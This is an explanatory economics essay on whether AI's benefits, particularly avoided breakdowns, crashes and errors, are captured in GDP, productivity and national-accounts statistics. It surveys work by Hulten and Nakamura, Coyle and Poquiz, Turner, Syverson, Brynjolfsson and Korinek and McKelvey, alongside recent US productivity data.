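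The outdated service life causes a second error. After ten years, the statisticians' records contain 400 machines, although 500 are running. Capital appears to have shrunk by a fifth with no loss of output, so measured total factor productivity rises. If these machines were the only capital and had a weight of 0.25, the rise would be about 5% over the decade. AI produced a real gain here, but it would appear in the productivity figures because of a mistake about how long machines last.

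Now suppose the manufacturer had built the longer life into the machines and statisticians had adjusted for it. They would count 40 new machines as 50 old ones, so real GDP would be $101 million instead of $100 million, and real depreciation would be $5 million instead of $4 million. NDP would again be $96 million. When firms only replace what wears out, investment and depreciation cancel, so NDP equals consumption however statisticians treat the machines' quality. For business equipment, the choice of deflator therefore affects NDP much less than GDP.

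The national accounts record depreciation on business equipment but not on household goods. A launderette's washing machine that lasts longer therefore raises NDP, while the same machine in a family's kitchen affects the figures only through the price index. If the machine lasts longer because an app tells the family when to change a belt, the price index doesn't capture the gain either, because the machine sold in the shop is the same as before. The family buys fewer washing machines and more of other things, and real GDP is unchanged.

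### Predictive maintenance

Businesses already use this kind of software for predictive maintenance. Sensors record a machine's vibration, temperature or power use, and a model trained on past failures estimates when a part is likely to fail. Engineers can then replace the part during a planned stop instead of after a breakdown.

Fewer breakdowns and longer-lasting equipment affect the national accounts differently. For example, a bottling plant might add $20,000 of value a day and lose ten days a year to breakdowns. A $25,000 annual software subscription cuts the lost days to six and the repair bill by $30,000. If the plant can sell the extra bottles, its value added rises by $85,000 a year, which is $80,000 of extra output plus the saving on repairs, less the subscription. If the software also extends the life of the plant's $1.1 million bottling line from ten years to eleven, annual depreciation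 falls from $110,000 to $100,000, which adds $10,000 to NDP and nothing to GDP.

Some of the change could lower measured GDP, because major overhauls count as investment and ordinary repairs do not. If a firm avoids a $60,000 overhaul by spending $60,000 on well-timed small repairs, final spending and the firm's value added both fall by $60,000.

Field studies can measure how large these effects are in real factories, and the results depend heavily on study design. Vendors typically compare breakdowns before and after installation, but firms tend to buy such systems after a bad year. A plant that averages ten breakdowns a year and buys the system after a year with 14 can expect about ten the next year even if the software does nothing, which would look like a 29% cut. A convincing study would install the system on some of a group of similar machines, ideally chosen at random, and count false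 alarms and parts replaced too early as well as breakdowns avoided.

Longer lifetimes are harder still to measure. If a firm fitted a monitoring system in 2025 to a new machine built to last ten years, nobody can know by late 2026 whether the machine will last twelve. Studies lasting one or two years can measure downtime, repair costs and the life of parts that wear out quickly, such as belts and bearings. For whole machines, they can at best check whether firms are scrapping older machines more slowly.

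Coyle and Poquiz note that official surveys typically ask whether a firm uses AI, but not which AI services it buys or how much it spends on them. A statistician who saw machinery orders fall would therefore have trouble telling whether firms were keeping their machines longer because of AI or just cutting investment.

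## The view that the gains disappear from the statistics

A tyre that lasts twice as long for the same price adds nothing to real output unless statisticians adjust for its longer life, and they usually don't. Some economists expect much of AI's value to go unrecorded in similar ways. They think GDP could stay flat or even fall while people become better off.

Proponents of this view give different reasons for it. Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura stress improvements in how people use what they buy. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz stress the transactions that AI makes unnecessary. Adair Turner and Martin Feldstein stress powerful technologies that become very cheap. Hulten, Nakamura and Feldstein wrote mostly about the internet and medicine, but their arguments also apply to AI.

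### Getting more out of the same goods

The most complete model, from Hulten and Nakamura's *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (2017), builds on an idea from the economist Kelvin Lancaster. In 1966 Lancaster proposed that people get well-being from the characteristics of goods and the way they combine them, not directly from the goods themselves, as economists usually assume. A dinner party, for example, combines a meal with a social setting and offers something that neither provides alone. Lancaster called the means of turning goods into well-being a consumption technology.

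Hulten and Nakamura add this technology to the standard model of growth, in which a production technology turns labour and capital into goods. Either technology can improve. A better production technology lets firms make the same goods with less labour and capital, which raises total factor productivity. A better consumption technology lets people reach the same well-being with fewer goods, and Hulten and Nakamura call this output-saving technical change. They write well-being per person as:

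U = m × e^(θt) × ρ(1 − σ) × Q/L

Q/L is output per worker, ρ is the share of people who work and σ is the share of output they save, so ρ(1 − σ) × Q/L is consumption per person. The constant m converts consumption into well-being, and θ is the yearly rate at which the consumption technology improves. If m, ρ and σ stay fixed, the equation in growth rates is:

u = θ + (q − ℓ)

Here u is the growth of well-being and q − ℓ is the growth of output per worker. If output per worker grows by 1.5% a year and θ is 1%, well-being grows by 2.5%, but someone who looks only at output sees 1.5%.

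In their later chapter on expanded GDP, Hulten and Nakamura split θ into two parts. β covers improvements to goods that add nothing to production costs, such as the longer-lasting tyre, and μ covers better ways of choosing and using goods, such as a warning to service a boiler.

Nobody can observe U or θ directly, so Hulten and Nakamura turn to the expenditure function, which gives the least a consumer must spend to reach a certain level of well-being:

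E(P, U*) = e^(−θt) × ξ(P, U*)

P stands for prices, U* is the chosen level of well-being and ξ is what it would cost without the improvement. As the consumption technology gets better, the same standard of living costs less, even if no shop cuts a price. The value of the change in dollars, V, is what people would be willing to pay for it. Hulten and Nakamura add V to GDP:

V = θ × GDP

expanded GDP = GDP + V = (1 + θ) × GDP

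### A repair that nobody needs

In an economy of identical households, each spends $40,000 a year, including $400 on washing-machine repairs. A free AI app then becomes available that detects from a machine's sound when its filter needs cleaning and alerts the household, and the breakdowns stop. Beyond the $400 saved on repairs, each household would have paid $100 a year to avoid the flooded floors and the days spent waiting for a repairer.

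| Per household | Before the app | Repairers move to other work | Repairers stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other goods and services | $39,600 | $40,000 | $39,600 |
| Repairs | $400 | $0 | $0 |
| GDP | $40,000 | $40,000 | $39,600 |
| V | – | $500 | $500 |
| Expanded GDP | $40,000 | $40,500 | $40,100 |

If the repairers find other work, GDP stays the same, as it did for crash repairs to family cars. But to live as well before the app as after it, a household would have needed $40,000 for other things, $400 for repairs and $100 to make up for the floods. Expanded GDP is therefore $40,500, and θ is 1.25%.

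If the repairers stay idle, GDP falls by 1% but expanded GDP rises slightly. That rise averages a large loss for the repairers with a gain for everyone else. It also excludes the value of the repairers' extra free time, because Hulten and Nakamura assume that people split their time between work and leisure in fixed proportions.

Hulten and Nakamura give the example of a free app that steers drivers around traffic jams. Drivers arrive sooner and use less petrol, so the app "shows up in GDP as a decline in output". Petrol sales do fall, but total GDP falls only if drivers don't spend the savings on something else and the resources that supplied the petrol go unused.

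The washing-machine app raises expanded GDP by 1.25% once. Households keep the benefit every year, but it doesn't add to growth again. If the app took five years to spread, it would add about 0.25 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Hulten and Nakamura warn that an estimate of V may reflect many years of improvement, so researchers must convert it to an annual rate before adding it to annual figures.

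### Transactions that no longer happen

Coyle and Poquiz apply the idea of output-saving change to AI. They suggest that "measured output could fall even as welfare rises", because AI removes work that used to count towards GDP. One of their examples is a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms accurately. If 1,000 people who would each have paid $80 to see a doctor get equally good advice from a free chatbot, recorded spending on doctors falls by $80,000 and nobody's health suffers.

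Coyle and Poquiz expect the effect to be strongest in the short run, and accept that total output may eventually rise as the economy adjusts. The chatbot doesn't lower GDP if the doctors fill the empty appointments with other patients. How quickly that happens depends far more on the labour market than on the statisticians' rules.

Public services are a harder case, because statisticians often value them by what they cost. If a welfare office uses AI to halve its wrong decisions and its budget stays the same, its recorded output doesn't change, although fewer families wrongly lose their benefits. Coyle and Poquiz say that AI's benefits here come from making services more effective rather than providing more of them. Where statisticians have tried to do better, mainly in health and education, they have mostly counted treatments or lessons, which would not show fewer wrong decisions either.

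Coyle and Poquiz also discuss gains inside firms, such as fewer errors, less downtime and better stock control. They cite the airline Qantas, which saved a significant amount of fuel by using AI to plan flight routes. These gains do reach the statistics, because an airline that burns less fuel has higher value added and TFP. But TFP is a residual, so a statistician who sees it rise can't tell whether the cause was better routes, fuller planes or an error in the capital figures. Coyle and Poquiz suggest collecting data on how firms work, such as audits of workflows. That would help explain growth that GDP already includes, whereas the welfare office's better decisions are missing from GDP altogether.

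### Technologies too cheap to count

In *AI Will Not Supercharge GDP* (2025), Adair Turner, who chaired the Institute for New Economic Thinking, imagines an AI-designed drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. In his scenario, automated factories running on cheap fusion power make it for almost nothing by 2070. Turner argues that it would barely register in the world's output figures. "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP," he writes. He sees the same process today when a drug loses its patent and its price drops towards the cost of making it.

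To test this, suppose an economy spends $100 billion a year on a drug and $900 billion on everything else. A new process cuts the labour needed to make the drug, and its price, by 90%. People take the same doses for $10 billion, and the freed workers make $90 billion of other things. The drug's share of spending falls from 10% to 1%, as Turner predicts, but real GDP rises by about 9% because the country has the same doses and more of everything else. A second 90% cut would raise real GDP by only 0.9%, because little labour is left to save.

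By contrast, if the price falls from $100 billion to $10 billion only because the maker has lost its patent, no labour is freed. Nominal GDP falls to $910 billion, while real GDP stays the same unless the lower price lets more people take the drug. The $90 billion moves from shareholders to patients. Turner is right that a cheap technology's share of GDP shrinks, but that share doesn't measure how much the technology has added to real GDP.

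Turner's imagined drug also raises a problem that the $100 billion drug does not. If the drug is cheap from the day it goes on sale, statisticians never see its price fall. Patients gain the value of a healthy century minus the few dollars they pay for it, but GDP includes only the few dollars.

Turner's earlier lecture, *Capitalism in the age of robots* (2018), also gave a reason for slow growth that has nothing to do with faulty statistics. Suppose 100 farmers double their productivity, so that 50 of them can grow all the food. If the other 50 become low-paid domestic servants, productivity rises much less in the whole economy than on the farms. If nobody can automate domestic service, overall productivity growth eventually falls towards zero, however fast farming improves. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar limit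 in calculations by an economist named Jones, which it describes as purely illustrative. In one of them, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence of hidden gains, because growth could really be slow.

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein argued more broadly, in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity* (2017), that official figures understate real growth because changes in quality are very hard to measure and the value of new products is even harder to measure. In a newspaper article that year, *We're Richer Than We Realize*, he wrote that households' pay had risen slowly but now bought new and better products "at little or no extra cost". Turner draws on the same work for the example of smartphones, which have thousands of times the processing power and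 memory of the largest computers of the 1960s, yet the telecoms industry's share of GDP has hardly changed.

Official US productivity growth averaged 2.0% a year over the 60 years to 2017. In *Reconsidering the Conventional Wisdom about Productivity* (International Economy, 2017), Feldstein wrote that the true rate might be substantially higher. He didn't estimate the error, and in a passage Hulten and Nakamura quote, he concluded that "substantial errors of unknown size remain".

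### What a perfect deflator would repair

Writers who hold this view often treat falling prices, free services and avoided harms as one problem. We can separate them by imagining a perfect deflator, one that adjusts every product's price for exactly what the product is worth to buyers rather than for what an improvement cost the maker.

Price cuts are easier to measure than the gains from new products. A perfect deflator would record the cheaper drug's price cut in full, and existing methods do this reasonably well when the product doesn't change. A new product has no earlier price, so economists would have to estimate its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it, and could then treat its launch as a fall from that price to the actual one. Hulten and Nakamura note that this requires a separate statistical model for every new product, which isn't practical for an agency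 that publishes prices every month.

Free services have no price to adjust. In 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, according to Coyle and Poquiz. Fewer than 4% of users were therefore paying for the standard subscription, and a better deflator for subscriptions would miss what the others gained. Feldstein complained about the same gap with Google and Facebook, in a passage that Econlib reproduces. Statisticians could, however, treat free AI features in paid software as an improvement in the software.

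A deflator can capture only part of the value of avoided harm. Suppose a $30,000 car gains an AI braking system at no extra charge, and buyers would have paid $2,000 for it. A perfect deflator would record a price cut of about 7%, and real output would rise to match. That $2,000 covers the repairs and injuries that buyers expect to avoid. But it doesn't include the benefit to a pedestrian whom the car doesn't hit, because the pedestrian didn't buy anything.

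Existing methods don't capture even the buyers' share of the gains well. Hulten and Nakamura say that a drop in accidents due to driverless cars is "not likely to appear in measures of output", because the US method counts only the maker's cost, and adding software to each car costs little.

Medicine shows what better deflators could capture. Hulten and Nakamura report that Dauda, Dunn and Hall adjusted US medical prices for patient outcomes and found that the adjusted prices fell by 4.8% a year relative to general inflation from 2001 to 2014. Using these prices would add nearly a percentage point a year to real consumption growth. Over the same years, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 39%, while spending per patient fell by 1%. A price index for treating heart attacks can include this gain, but it would miss the gain if AI persuaded someone to take medicine that prevented the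 heart attack, because there would be no treatment to price.

Hulten and Nakamura give an example of prevention that is almost free. Among people who had just had a stroke or ministroke, 12 weeks of aspirin cut the risk of another stroke or a heart attack from 4.3% to 1.9%. They put the cost at about $40 for each stroke or heart attack avoided, at a cent a tablet. GDP includes the tablets, but the avoided strokes affect it only through any hospital spending and lost work they would have caused.

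| Gain | Would a perfect deflator count it? |
|---|---|
| An existing drug becomes cheaper to make | Yes |
| A new drug is cheap from its launch | Yes, if economists can estimate its reservation price |
| A free chatbot gives useful advice | No |
| A safer car protects its buyer | Yes |
| A safer car protects a pedestrian | No |
| A free app prevents a breakdown | No |
| A welfare office makes fewer mistakes | Only if statisticians also measure its output by results |

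Hulten and Nakamura's equations lead to a similar conclusion. If statisticians measured quality perfectly, measured output growth would include β, and growth in well-being would exceed it only by μ. Better price indices would therefore help measure the benefits of the safer car and the longer-lasting tyre, but not those of the washing-machine app, which are all μ.

### How much went missing before

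The internet is the closest precedent, and studies of it suggest that measurement errors were too small to explain the slowdown in growth. Groshen and colleagues estimated that errors in price indices lowered measured US growth by about 0.4 percentage points in 2015, when real GDP grew by around 2%. Only 0.04 points of this came from computer and internet services bought by households. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf also found considerable errors, but no sign that they had grown since the early 2000s, as Hulten and Nakamura acknowledge. A constant error lowers measured growth by the same amount every year, so it can't explain why growth slowed. Chad Syverson concluded that the unrecorded value of the internet fell far short of the $2.7 trillion or more in output that the US lost to the slowdown.

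Hulten and Nakamura reply that errors in GDP should be small if most of the value is outside GDP. If digital services were worth an unrecorded $1 trillion, which they call "a big 'if'", expanded GDP in 2015 would have been $19 trillion instead of $18 trillion, and the digital share would have been about 5%, nearly ten times its share of GDP. Estimates of the internet's value range from $100 billion to well over $1 trillion, so this reply shows only that a large gap is possible. None of these estimates was designed to measure accidents, frauds or breakdowns that never occurred, so digital services are a weak guide to AI that mainly prevents harm.

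### Valuing what nobody can observe

National accountants could object that GDP adds up actual payments, while expanded GDP depends on utility, the economists' term for well-being, which nobody can observe. Hulten and Nakamura agree that utility has no natural unit, but answer that expanded GDP needs only V, the dollar amount people would pay for the improvement, and not a measure of how much happier it makes them. Governments already use estimates of this kind when they decide on regulations and roads.

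They also argue that real GDP already depends on utility. When a statistician counts a faster computer as 18% more computer, that figure comes from what buyers will pay for the extra speed. An accountant who accepts this adjustment can't reject V just because it rests on people's preferences. This is a good answer to the claim that expanded GDP is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate V accurately enough to publish it every year.

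Estimates of what separate services are worth can't simply be added together. Suppose two free apps each warn of the same washing-machine fault. A household with neither would pay $500 a year for one of them, but a household with both would pay nothing to keep either one, since the other would do the job. Adding the separate estimates could give $1,000 or nothing, when the two apps together are worth $500. The same problem arises whenever a new service changes the price or usefulness of other things. Hulten and Nakamura accept that most existing studies are incomplete because they value one service at a time.

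The model also treats the whole population as one average consumer. Minimally invasive surgery may transform the lives of a few thousand patients and still look minor when averaged over a country. The benefits of avoiding harm are often concentrated in this way, because most people would never have had the crash or the stroke. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so preventing a fraud that would ruin a poor household can count for less than sparing a rich one an inconvenience. Hulten and Nakamura leave the weighing of different people's gains to later research, since it requires value judgements.

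They propose to publish expanded GDP in a satellite account, a set of figures kept separate from GDP, so that uncertain estimates don't affect the main series. For the washing-machine app, part of V would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could compare repair records from before and after the app was introduced to estimate how much of the $400 it saved, if they also had a group of households without it. The $100 that each household would pay to avoid the floods doesn't appear on any bill, so researchers would have to ask people or infer it from their choices, as surveys of AI's worth to its users now try to do.

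## The view that most of the gains reappear as other output

Some economists expect AI's gains to reach GDP because preventing harm frees money and labour for other uses. If a household no longer needs a $400 washing-machine repair, it can spend the money on something else, and the repairer can do other work. National accounts don't record a flood that never happened, but they can record what is produced with the resources that floods used to take up. On this view, most of what AI achieves will eventually appear in the statistics as extra meals, machines and hours of work.

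### Where the savings go

Businesses bear much of the cost of accidents, fraud and breakdowns, and they count it as an input. A delivery firm that cuts its repair bill by $30,000 raises its value added by $30,000 even if it delivers no more parcels. But the garage that did the repairs loses $30,000 of sales. GDP rises only when the mechanics produce something for somebody else, so even the GDP gain from business savings depends on redeployment, the move of workers and capital from defensive work into other production.

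For the gains to reappear as other output, households have to spend the money they save, or someone else has to borrow and spend it. A family that avoids a $4,000 car repair and buys a new kitchen gives a joiner the work that the mechanic lost. If the family deposits the money and the bank lends it to a bakery for an oven, the oven counts in GDP as investment. This doesn't happen if families hold on to the money and nobody borrows it, or if they spend it on imports such as foreign holidays. A central bank can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, and a cheaper currency may bring in export orders, but both take time.

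People who avoid injury also add output by working. Suppose that crashes keep another ten people from working in the economy of 1,000 workers. Halving the crashes lets five of them work, and they make 5 units a year. GDP and hours both rise by about 0.5%, so output per hour stays the same. A parent who no longer has to spend a month nursing a child also adds to GDP, but a retired passenger who avoids a disabling hip injury does not.

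### Three cases of redeployment

When AI halves crashes in that economy, 25 of the 50 mechanics have no repairs left to do. The earlier figures assumed that all 25 moved to other jobs. The table adds a case where 15 move and one where none do. It leaves out the cost of the AI and the five people who avoid injury, and it assumes that everyone employed works the same hours.

| | Before | Full redeployment | Partial (15 of 25) | None |
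|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 975 |
| Things people want | 950 | 975 | 965 | 950 |
| GDP, households own the vehicles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 975 |
| GDP per worker | $1.000 | $1.000 | $1.000 | $1.000 |
| GDP, delivery firms own the vehicles | 950 | 975 | 965 | 950 |
| GDP per worker | $0.950 | $0.975 | $0.975 | $0.974 |

Whether the displaced mechanics find new jobs determines what happens to GDP and hours worked, but it has almost no effect on productivity. If delivery firms own the vehicles, output per worker rises by about 2.6% either way, and if households own them, it doesn't change. An economist therefore can't tell from output per hour alone whether the mechanics have found other work.

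The cases fit one formula:

change in GDP = F × (s − i) + H

F is the value of the defensive work that is no longer needed, here 25. s is the share of it that businesses used to pay for, and i is the share that the economy fails to replace with other output. H is what people produce because they avoided an injury. Leaving H aside, GDP falls whenever i is larger than s. If delivery firms own 40% of the vehicles and 10 of the 25 mechanics stay idle, s and i are both 0.4. GDP then doesn't change, although half as many people get hurt and the country has 15 more units of things people want.

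If all the resources freed from repair work are redeployed, other output replaces the repairs. GDP grows only to the extent that businesses were paying for those repairs, because it already included the repairs that households bought.

The mechanics might also find work that pays less. If all 25 take jobs where they produce $0.60 of output instead of $1, GDP is the same as in the partial case, 990 or 965. Nobody is unemployed this time, so the shortfall appears as lower productivity. Output per worker falls by 1% in the household economy and rises by only 1.6% in the delivery economy.

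Fewer hours need not be a loss either. Everyone could work 2.5% less and share the remaining work. GDP would be 975 or 950, the same as if 25 people had lost their jobs, because it leaves out leisure. But people would have as many of the things they want as before, and more free time.

The speed at which mechanics find new work matters as well. If a fifth of those still out of work find jobs each year, just over half of the original group are still idle after three years. In the household economy, GDP drops from 1,000 to 975 and then climbs slowly back to 1,000. Someone who knew nothing about crashes would see a mild recession and a weak recovery, and would have no reason to think people were better off.

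### An earlier search for hidden gains

If avoided harm mostly reappears as other output, economists who look for large hidden gains should find little. They looked for such gains when US labour productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3% a year between 2005 and late 2015. Some economists, including Feldstein and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, suggested that part of the slowdown was an illusion, because smartphones, social networks and downloads gave people far more than they paid for.

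*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) first estimates how much output the statistics would have to miss for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. Had productivity kept growing at its earlier pace, GDP in 2015 would have been about 15%, or $2.7 trillion, higher. That is $8,400 for every person in the country, and all of it would have to be value that people did not already enjoy in 2004.

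The slowdown occurred in 29 of the 30 rich countries for which Syverson had data, not just the United States, and average growth fell from 2.58% to 1.38% a year. If unrecorded digital gains were the cause, growth should have slowed more in countries that used or produced more digital technology. Syverson found no such relationship with either the share of households with broadband or digital industries' share of the economy.

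Syverson then collected estimates of what the internet was worth to its users beyond what they paid, and updated them to 2015. Those based on what people paid for broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion, less than 5% of the $2.7 trillion in missing output. To get the largest estimate, which also valued people's time, he extended a method by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, counting 10.8 hours a day as leisure and pricing each hour at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Even with these generous assumptions, the gain since 2004 was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

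Another check used the industries that make and service digital technology, whose real value added grew by about $545 billion between 2004 and 2015. To account for the whole gap, they would have had to create another five times that amount in unrecorded value, making their true growth six times the measured rate.

The last check compared total income with total spending, which should both equal GDP. If firms paid workers to make products and then gave the products away, income would exceed spending. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it came from unusually high profits while labour's share was falling. Syverson considered none of the four checks decisive alone and rested his case on all of them together.

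David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official price indices for computers and communications equipment, which had not fallen enough to reflect better quality. The corrections raised productivity growth more before 2004 than afterwards, because the United States later made less of this equipment at home, so the slowdown became slightly worse. The three economists accepted that free digital services had brought people large benefits, but argued that most of these lay outside the market, because people were getting more out of their own time.

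### How far the tests apply to avoided harm

Much of the value of avoided harm also lies outside the market, so agreeing with Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf about the slowdown doesn't settle how large that value is. Syverson's checks apply unevenly to that value.

The internet estimates are based on what people would give up to keep their connection. They therefore include social networks and video, but not automatic braking or a bank's fraud checks, which people would still have without broadband. They also leave out benefits to people who didn't buy the product, such as a pedestrian whom a safer car avoids hitting. Syverson acknowledged that some new technologies don't need the internet, but noted that they would have to be worth at least as much as the largest internet estimate to explain most of the slowdown.

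Comparing value with the sellers' output is a weak test of prevention. Five dollars of unrecorded benefit for every dollar of extra output sounds implausible for a telecoms company, but the ratio can be far higher for prevention, as it is for aspirin given to people who have just had a stroke. Income and output don't capture avoided harm either, because preventing a crash doesn't in itself create wages or sales.

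The comparison between countries is the easiest to adapt. Researchers could rank countries by how far crashes, fraud or breakdowns have fallen, and see whether measured growth has been weaker where they fell most, after allowing for other causes. AI has not yet been widely used for long enough to do this convincingly.

Syverson's most useful contribution to the question may be his starting point, how much new value the theory requires. Ending a harm can't be worth more than the harm costs, and it adds to growth only while the harm is falling. Someone who believes that AI's unrecorded benefits are worth trillions of dollars a year should be able to name harms of that size that AI has already reduced. The tests do not show, however, that the resources released by digital technology found other uses, because a real slowdown could occur whether they were redeployed well or badly.

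### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Productivity has since picked up. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in March, and cover businesses outside farming.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

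Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported slightly lower figures from the same agency, with 2.1% for 2025. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported from the agency's preliminary release that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, the most recent available, and by 2.1% over the previous four quarters. Single-quarter rates are volatile. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is also 2.2%, so the slower growth from 2007 to 2019 was the exception.

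The measure misses avoided harm outside the business sector. It covers about 76% of GDP and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households, including the housing that homeowners provide for themselves. If a leak detector saves a homeowner $1,000 and the family spends the money in restaurants, business output and business hours both rise, so output per hour hardly changes. The measure also doesn't count reductions in mistakes at public hospitals or welfare offices.

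Brynjolfsson now argues that AI's gains are visible. In February 2026 he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His evidence was that the number of jobs created in 2025 had been revised down from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP was on course to grow at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter. Output therefore seemed to be growing with far fewer new workers than first reported.

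Official figures were lower. Business output grew at a 2.6% rate in that quarter according to the March release, and at 1.5% according to the figures Used Car News carried. Official productivity growth for the year was 2.1 or 2.2%, well short of 2.7% and below the 3.0% of 2024, when fewer firms were using AI. Brynjolfsson had said that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. In the three quarters since, growth has stayed above its pre-pandemic rate but has not clearly accelerated.

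Brynjolfsson's critics doubt that AI is the cause. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure, rather than the use of AI, may explain much of the growth, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps firms adopt AI. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* notes that productivity improved well before most firms took up AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labour-saving equipment. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

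The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly. How much of that investment added to GDP depends on imports, because a chip made in Taiwan counts as investment and is then subtracted as an import. Building a data centre counts as final output whether or not the AI inside it ever prevents a fraud.

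Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better measure for detecting fewer breakdowns and less scrap, since it removes the contribution of extra equipment. Suppose output grows by 2.6% and hours by 0.4%, as in 2025, while capital grows by 4% and has a weight of 0.4. Labour productivity rises by 2.2%, but TFP rises by only about 0.8% (2.6 − 1.6 − 0.24). In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster found a similar gap in the real figures, with strong growth in labour productivity but only modest growth in the bank's own TFP index. They found no strong evidence of a new era of fast growth, though they noted that the signals were just as mixed in the early 1990s, shortly before productivity growth sped up.

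Some economists already see AI's effects in productivity data. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) divides the economy into an upstream sector that creates knowledge, such as software, and a downstream sector that uses it. Upstream firms that become better at writing software raise national productivity in proportion to their size. Downstream firms raise it by giving each worker more software to use. Adding these effects, the paper attributes half of US productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and the research behind it, as well as half of the acceleration from 0.8% a year in 2012–17 to 2.0% in 2017–24.

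They compare AI with steam, whose engine-building industry took about a century to reach 4% of GDP. Software production is already about that size in some economies, so improvements in it add more to growth from the start. From this they project that AI could add up to one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe.

The study's historical estimate covers all software and begins five years before ChatGPT, and it would credit a payroll program in the same way as a fraud detector. Growth accounting also assigns growth by cost shares, so it can show that firms used more software while productivity rose, but not that the software caused the rise. The study is good evidence that digital technology shows up in the statistics, but it is much less useful for estimating how much of the effect comes from AI, and it does not help separate software that prevents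 losses from other software.

Poor redeployment would show first in hours worked, which grew only 0.4% in 2025 and at a rate of 0.1% in the third quarter of 2026. That could mean that workers whom AI replaced are not finding other jobs, but slower workforce growth would have the same effect. In September 2026 employers had 7.52 million vacancies, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million, according to the Times of Oman. These figures don't suggest that many mechanics are out of work, but finding out where the mechanics went would take payroll or tax records that follow individuals from job to job.

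### Why AI's mark could be small so far

The simplest explanation is that the gains really are small. The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI can do by the cost it saves, and got a rise in TFP of less than 0.66% over ten years, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). AI can do many more tasks now than when he made the estimate. His method also counts savings only on tasks that AI takes over. It would include hardly any of a body-shop mechanic's tasks, even though safer cars make half of the mechanic's work unnecessary.

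Slow adoption is another explanation. In December 2025, about 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*. The share was over 35% in the information sector but only 10 to 15% in manufacturing and retail, where much of the scrap, downtime and theft occurs. If AI use in those sectors catches up, these losses should fall.

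Even firms that have adopted AI may look less productive for a while. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson described this pattern in 2021 as the productivity J-curve. A new technology needs new processes and trained staff, and firms pay for these long before they benefit. For example, a firm might have 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. If it assigns ten of them to redesigning the work around AI for two years, its output falls to 90 units a year. In the third year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by 28%, although the true improvement is 15%.

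The redesign was a product worth about 10 units a year, but official statistics did not count it. The J-curve is therefore a theory of measurement error, from an economist who had found such errors too small to explain the last productivity slowdown. It also complicates Brynjolfsson's claim that the US is entering a "harvest phase", because the statistics understate the gain during the investment phase and overstate it early in the harvest.

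Software that a firm writes for itself counts as investment in the national accounts, but much of the spending that goes with it doesn't. The Brookings article lists curated datasets, prompt libraries, internal tests and new working routines among the things that firms usually record as running costs. Suppose a bank spends $10 million on preparing data and routines for a fraud detector. Value added that year is $10 million lower if the money counts as a running cost than if it counts as investment. The 2025 edition of the SNA classes data as an asset, so part of this spending should move into investment as countries adopt the new rules.

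The remaining explanation is that statisticians undercount what AI itself produces. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, used the electricity consumption of US data centres to estimate how many hours AI chips were running, then priced those hours at market rents. On this basis, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They also tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability, allowed for the longer answers that newer models give, and found that the price of using AI at a constant quality falls by about 94% a year. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much AI as it did a year earlier. Together with better training methods and more computing power, this implies that real AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025.

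Official price indices fall much more slowly than this. Even in fast-moving fields such as semiconductors, statisticians treat a fall of 20 to 30% a year as exceptional. But most of the difference cancels out in GDP, because businesses buy most AI services as inputs. Korinek and McKelvey therefore propose a separate "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as if it were a foreign country that buys electricity and chips from the human economy and sells it AI services. They present the measure as a companion to GDP and consider the standard accounts adequate for now, while AI is still a small input. Korinek worked on the paper as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and also works at the Anthropic Institute.

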